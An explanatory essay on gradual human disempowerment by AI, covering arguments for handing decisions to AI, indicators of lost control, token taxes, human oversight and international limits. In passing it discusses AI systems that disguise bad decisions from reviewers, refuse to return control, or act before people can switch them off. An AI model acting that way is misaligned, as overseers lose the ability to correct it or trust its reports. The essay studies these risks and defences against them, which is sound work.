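Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues are too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could be much better in every respect. Leaving the big decisions to humans might then look like leaving them to a ten-year-old. Handing those decisions to AI could increase people's "effective control", because people would get the results they wanted more often. Refusing to hand them over could be a grave mistake.

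A health minister who can't get hospitals to shorten their waiting lists has little control over waiting times. If she lets an AI system run the hospitals and the lists get shorter, she gains control over waiting times by giving up control over how the hospitals are run.

This suggests a future missing from Clarke's list, because all four of his end states assume that nobody has fully solved alignment. With well-aligned AI, people might live well and use most of humanity's potential. Lost potential would then be a reason to hand decisions over to AI, if people would waste more of that potential by making the decisions themselves.

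Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state could bring enormous benefits, and they don't regard AI-made culture as obviously bad in itself. The dispute is mainly about how well people could know that an AI system was aligned. Davidson agrees that alignment means more than not trying to kill everyone. Without strong evidence of deep alignment, he would want any company run entirely by AI to ultimately have a human owner.

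The minister in the hospital example may later decide that preventing illness matters more than shortening waiting lists. A system that ignored her and kept shortening the lists would be giving her what she used to want. So effective control has to include the power to redirect the system after changing one's mind.

### Did people ever have much control?

If people have never steered civilisation, they can't lose the ability to do so. Nobody decided to have an industrial revolution, and competition has often forced states to adopt whatever made them stronger, whether or not it was good for their people. Even medieval kings, who in theory had almost unlimited power, depended on nobles who could remove them. On this view, a future in which human intentions have only a small share of influence would be much like the present, since they already compete with many other forces. If people never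 had much control, they also had little chance of achieving the best possible future, so they might lose little in expectation.

The objection has some force against anyone who thinks humanity controls its future today. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that AI could remove the limit that people's usefulness has set on how badly things can go, even under governments that seized property, revoked rights or committed genocide. They don't claim that today's institutions give people everything they want, so the objection barely weakens the argument from survival.

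People have also achieved a great deal with only weak control over their future. Governments that agreed on little else worked together to eradicate smallpox, which had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. If AI systems could have blocked that campaign, people would have lost something valuable, even if they had little control overall.

### Would it matter if successors took over?

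Some people think the future could go well without humans in charge, or even without humans. They think what matters is whether somebody leads a valuable life, and that an AI system with its own values could do so. By analogy, parents don't usually think it's a catastrophe that their children will outlive them and disagree with them.

Under Ord's definition, slow extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors replaced people. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude successors to our species. He wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential, but they accept that anyone who thinks successors could preserve humanity's prospects would have to classify it differently.

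Not every successor to humanity would make the future good. Bostrom has imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised away consciousness, a "Disneyland with no children". If AI systems felt nothing and pursued only profitable trades with each other, their economy could fill the galaxy without benefiting anyone. Researchers have not yet agreed on a test for whether an AI system is conscious.

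The belief that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity could also spread for bad reasons. In Davidson's story, people use it to excuse what competition pushes them to do, so its popularity would be no evidence that it was true. Davidson does say that letting AI succeed humanity would be good if the AI were well aligned.

Even excellent successors wouldn't make up for harm to people alive at the time. Many British settlers in New Zealand and their descendants have lived good lives, but that didn't compensate the Māori for the land they lost. So the successor view is much less convincing as a reply to someone who is about to lose their home than as a reply to the argument from lost potential, where it is strongest. If it is right, the other 99% in the small-share state may not go to waste.

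### Can people take the decisions back?

Suppose a country has 100 important decisions to make. People would get 60 of them right and later reverse half their mistakes, so 80 would turn out well. A well-aligned AI system would get 90 right and a badly aligned one 50, and nobody can tell in advance which kind they have.

If the country can't take the decisions back, handing them over is better on average only if the chance of good alignment is above 75%. If it can take them back as soon as it discovers bad alignment, it can expect about 90 good decisions if alignment is good and about 80 if it is bad, so it has little to lose by trying.

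At 90% confidence in the AI system, the ability to take decisions back is worth three good decisions out of 100. If keeping that ability meant the system made over three fewer good decisions per 100, the country would do better without it. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the ability would be worth far more if one of them could cause human extinction.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can revoke the delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki consider delegation an existential danger only when people permanently lose the power to take it back. The argument from mistakes doesn't apply to delegation that people can revoke, and the argument from survival is only a weak objection to it. Davidson's case for handing over decisions would be almost as strong if people could reverse the handover. But the right to revoke delegation is useless once nobody has the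 skills to do the work without AI.

A well-aligned AI system would return control to people if they asked, and that may be enough for Davidson. Sparrow would say that people still depended on the system's good will, and that they would be free only if they could take control back even when it refused. The two might disagree about whether people were free even if they agreed on every fact about the system.

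A few people have reasons to want an irreversible handover. The AI in Luck's example can prevent the attack on other civilisations only if people can't switch it off first. Someone who thinks AI systems deserve to govern themselves might object to taking power back from them, much as people would object to parents retaking control of their grown children.

Countries might also want to bind themselves. Davidson suggests that a firm commitment between rival states might require each to hand full military power to AI, and neither could rely on one that the other could cancel at any time. The two could instead let an AI system enforce a treaty under an arrangement that they could end only together. Each country would give up some control, but people could still take it back.

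## How could one tell that control is slipping, and what could prevent it?

A country can take decisions back only if it notices in time that it is losing the power to do so, and most statistics on AI would give it little warning. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) brings together figures on investment, jobs, robots, adoption by firms and data centres' electricity use, and concludes that no single indicator captures the shift to AI agents. Investment figures, such as the $252.3 billion that companies put into AI in 2024, show how much AI they are buying, but a country could use a great deal of AI and still be able to overrule it.

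Sienicki and Sienicki imagine a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). Statisticians could not look up a country's position on it, because someone would first have to judge whose influence counts and over which decisions. They could, however, count several things that are relevant to it.

### Five possible indicators

| Indicator | Worrying change | What else could cause it | Do data exist? |
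|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls for many years | Imports, dominant firms, accounting changes | Yes, in national accounts |
| Share of public revenue that comes from wages | It falls | Tax reform, an oil boom, an ageing population | Mostly, though income tax also covers investment income |
| Share of consequential decisions made without human review | It rises | Automation of easy cases, a new definition of "consequential" | Hardly any, because public registers list AI systems, not decisions |
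| How often officials reverse an AI recommendation | It falls | Better AI | Only for a few tools, such as risk scores in some American courts |
| Whether a service can run without AI | Drills fail, or nobody holds them | Poor preparation, staff shortages | Some, for computer failures in general |

Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to follow but hard to interpret. In the United States it fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before chatbots could do office work. A fall can also be temporary. Irwin and colleagues cite "Engels' pause", the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated although output per worker was rising. Wages later recovered, but a statistician in 1820 couldn't have known that they would. Labour's share can also hold steady while most workers lose, if a few people earn enormous salaries, because even a chief executive's salary counts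 as labour income.

Personal income taxes and social contributions supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. If that share falls, governments may have less to fear from a strike. But the share would also fall if a government taxed AI successfully. Suppose a government raises 100, 60 of it from workers, and then adds 40 from a new tax on AI. The workers' share drops from 60% to 43%, although a strike would cost the treasury as much as before. The amount workers pay therefore matters as well as their share.

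Counting unreviewed decisions requires a definition of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people in the loop, who approve each decision, people on the loop, who monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people over the loop, who set its objectives and check overall results. A survey should count decisions under each arrangement separately, but some of the approvals it counts as human control could still be formalities. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites cases of AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved the system's output in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. At that speed, one person could approve 1,440 cases in an eight-hour day, and all of them would count as reviewed.

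The reversal rate has a similar weakness, because it can fall either when the AI improves or when officials miss more of its errors. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch 80% of its errors. They reverse 8% of its recommendations and miss errors in 2% of cases. Now suppose the reversal rate drops to 2%. If this is because the AI errs in only 2.5% of cases, officials miss errors in just 0.5%. If it is because tired officials catch only 20% of the errors, they miss them in 8%. An inspector could tell the difference by planting cases with known errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to baggage scans.

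The last of the five indicators is the most direct, because only it measures whether people could take control back. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the term "handover" for people taking over when an AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Ireland's health service had to do something similar in May 2021, when criminals attacked its computers. Staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took months. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating patients, because doctors and nurses still knew how to do the work. An agency could test whether its own staff still know how by having each office work without AI for one week a year, which would reduce its annual AI use by about 2%.

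### When an indicator becomes a target

Any of these measures can become unreliable once somebody's budget or career depends on the result. Officials who have to reverse 5% of recommendations can pick cases where the reversal makes no difference. An agency that knows the date of a drill can bring back retired staff for the week. Unannounced tests help, especially if the people who run them gain nothing from a good result.

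Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture with four components: how much of the culture people consume was made by people, how much people decide what gets distributed, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. If any component fell by more than a set number of points within twelve months, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies using the AI would bear the burden of proof. But with a threshold of five points, a component could lose four points a year and fall from 90 to 10 in twenty years without triggering an investigation. A fixed minimum, which Sahoo proposes for diversity, would catch such a decline. Companies could still inflate the first component by paying people to put their names to songs that AI had written.

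### Taxing AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on the price of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, to replace some of the revenue that governments would lose as wages fall. The money would go to the country where the customer is, even if the model runs abroad, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

The firms that rent out computing power would check how many tokens a developer had sold. If they couldn't verify the number, they would assume the average for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard oil prices to stop companies from under-reporting. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself.

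Developers would probably pass much of the tax on to customers, and the poorest of them might stop using AI. Nobody has tried such a tax. Irwin and colleagues present it as a research agenda and concede that the first two checks are unsolved problems. Companies could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own machines. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to when European countries taxed digital services.

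The design has weaknesses too. The tax would exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment, so a lender that replaced its loan reviewers with AI would pay nothing extra. The tax would therefore raise money without making human workers more competitive. It also might not raise much. If people spent 5% of national output on AI for their own use, a 10% tax would bring in 0.5% of output. In the earlier example of falling wages, the most a government could raise by taxing labour fell by 28% of output.

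Irwin and colleagues prefer their token tax to a tax on computation. If a developer halved the computing needed for an answer, a computation tax would raise half as much, whereas they say the token tax would raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but theirs is a percentage of the price, so revenue would fall whenever competition made tokens cheaper. They also limit the proposal to the period when people are still the main consumers. Once AI systems did most of the consuming, people would need more protection, but the tax would no longer provide it.

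### Sharing the ownership

If wages disappear, people could live on dividends. A government could buy shares for a public fund at taxpayers' expense, or make companies issue new shares to the fund at existing owners' expense. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, so such an arrangement can last for decades. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Most Alaskans had other income, but a cut like that would be much harder on people who lived on the dividend.

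The state could instead give each citizen shares to keep, which a governor couldn't cut so easily. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers ended up controlling large companies. A ban on selling would prevent this. The government would also have to keep adding shares in new companies, or its citizens could miss out on the new wealth, like the English aristocrats in Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin.

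A large public fund could use its shareholder votes as well as its dividends. Like the large pension fund in the earlier example, a public fund that owned 40% of the market would gain by insisting that companies keep people in charge. But its managers would have enormous power, so citizens would need to be able to remove them.

### Auditors and experts who don't depend on the industry

Governments already rely on audits, and most proposals would have companies choose and pay their own auditors. A 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative at factories in Gujarat, India. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. AI companies could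 similarly pay into a pool that a regulator would use to hire auditors. This would work less well if nobody knew what to measure, since a model's safety is much harder to recheck than pollution.

Regulators also need their own experts, and a crisis can take those experts away from long-term work. Sahoo proposes writing prevention budgets into the constitution, so that only a supermajority could change them. Sahoo accepts that taxpayers would sometimes pay experts with little to do in order to keep them. But the rule would also protect useless agencies, and it wouldn't stop companies from offering the best people several times their salary. Sahoo's simulation provides no evidence that protected budgets would work.

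### A right to a human decision

A government could let citizens demand that an official decide their case, or reserve certain decisions for people. The official must be able to do more than sign off on the AI's decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling the system must not damage the official's career. Workload matters too, since a reviewer who has to close fifty cases a day has an incentive to agree with the AI.

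Even well-designed human oversight can weaken over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them, and people who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it. Programmers sometimes take an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If developers train the agent on careless approvals, it may learn to repeat its mistakes.

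Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers, training in recognising fatigue, and ways to maintain professional skills. Employers would bear most of the cost of the slower work and extra staff. The evidence for the problem, partly from decades of research on older kinds of automation, is better than the evidence that these remedies work with AI agents.

Reviewing fewer cases more carefully might help. A lender with 10,000 applications and fifty hours of reviewers' time a day can spend 18 seconds on each application or six minutes on one in twenty. Six minutes is enough to read a bank statement. The lender could choose most of the sample at random and let refused applicants ask for a review, though it would need more staff if many did.

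### Is it any use to keep people in decisions?

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, people disagreed about the value of keeping humans in the loop. One participant took the paper's position to be that alignment will improve step by step but never reach a point where people can hand over all the work, so they would have to stay in the loop for at least many decades. A critic replied that this wouldn't help if powerful and fundamentally misaligned systems were in charge of everything else. Another participant thought that if a capable AI system were truly aligned to you, it would be better to let it make all your decisions than to ask it for advice.

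Both critics have a point, because human review improves results most when an AI system makes mistakes fairly often and doesn't disguise them. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the good decisions corrects 25 and spoils about 10. If the system gets only two wrong, the same reviewer corrects one and still spoils about 10, so review does more harm than good. If the system disguises its bad decisions, the reviewer may catch none of them.

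But officials who still decide cases keep the skills they would need to take over from the AI, and they can refuse an improper order. A country might reasonably accept nine more bad decisions in a thousand to keep those safeguards, at least where no single mistake is disastrous. It would still need aligned AI, because reviewers can't protect anyone if all their information comes from a deceptive system. So reviewers should have some evidence outside the system's control, such as an interview with the borrower.

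One defender of the paper argued that if AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, waiting hours or weeks for people to decide would be "organizational suicide". An institution that wants to keep people in charge may therefore need its rivals to do the same.

### Agreeing on limits

For many services, a national law requiring human review would be enough. Lenders mostly compete with others in the same country, so if all of them had to keep human review, none would lose business by it, though borrowers would pay slightly more. Courts barely compete. Armies and software companies compete across borders, so they would need an international agreement.

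A limit on how fast developers build more capable models would give everyone else time to adapt. Amodei has proposed a fairly concrete version, with assessors inside each company and a temporary ban on using a new model to improve its successors. Developers would lose sales, and patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped find.

Arms control offers some evidence that rivals can verify such promises. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. AI models are harder to count than missiles because anyone with access to a model can copy it. Advanced chips are easier to track than models. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching, for tax purposes, an international chip register and hardware that could confirm how chips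 are used. The same tools might reveal a forbidden training run, but they wouldn't show whether people such as bank managers read what they sign.

Participants in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* saw two more ways agreements could fail. Good evidence that a system is aligned may stay expensive even after alignment becomes cheap, which would give companies that skip the checks an advantage. And if half the relevant leaders let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty on oversight while the other half stay out, the race continues. One participant suggested that small groups could leave and found colonies in space, where fewer people would have to agree. Another pointed out that colonies dependent on AI would face the same risk.

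### AI that helps people judge

Bad proxies persist partly because people find it hard to work out what they want and whether they are getting it. An AI adviser could explain the likely effects of a policy, point out where a voter's wishes conflict and present the best case against the voter's first answer. Its developer could judge it by whether people still endorsed their decisions a year later, instead of whether they enjoyed the conversation. The developer would lose business if customers preferred flattery.

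There is some evidence that AI can help groups find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported that a language model wrote statements of common ground for small groups of people in Britain discussing divisive issues. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a group can agree on something foolish, so agreement is only a proxy for good judgment.

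One participant in the online discussion doubted that AI could supply wisdom its users lack, an idea he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". He imagined American officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when rules prevented many laboratories from testing for the virus. Half ask their AI how to allow testing, and the others ask how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. Each AI does what its user wants, yet testing may well remain illegal. A developer could build AI that makes people wiser, but that AI would be deliberately changing its users to fit the developer's idea of wisdom.

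Kulveit shared part of this worry. He thinks people's values conflict, and that a system trying to work out their implications could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He added that current AI systems already do a lot of this working out, with results that sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* would leave more of the judging to people. It proposes that randomly chosen citizens, with independent advisers, set binding priorities for AI that affects culture before companies release it. Ireland used a similar assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its abortion law. The assembly recommended reform in 2017, and voters approved the change by referendum the following year. It could only advise, however, so it is weaker evidence for assemblies whose decisions would bind a government. An assembly could also fail if its members relied on the AI they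 were supposed to judge.

### Does anyone have a plan?

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that no one had a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggested directions for research instead: measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and studying how to align a whole civilisation. One participant in the discussion had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, for details of how the future might go well once AI matches people at most work. He heard of no plan beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The closest thing he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, which barely covers power or the state. Another participant agreed that the companies don't really have plans, but doubted that detailed ones would be very useful when so much is uncertain.

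More proposals have appeared since then, some quite concrete. Irwin and colleagues describe how to collect a tax, Mitchell and colleagues how to support overseers, and Amodei how to slow down developers. Each covers one part of the problem. Sahoo's two papers cover the most, from protected budgets to an international body that would coordinate rules on culture. But votes in that body would depend on cultural diversity instead of wealth or AI capability, and the countries that lead in AI would have little reason to join beyond easier access to other members' markets. None of these proposals explains how to get from today's governments to the institutions it needs while companies and states keep competing.

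A single government could still start with the measures that are fairly cheap and need no treaty, such as drills without AI, planted errors and auditors paid from a common pool.
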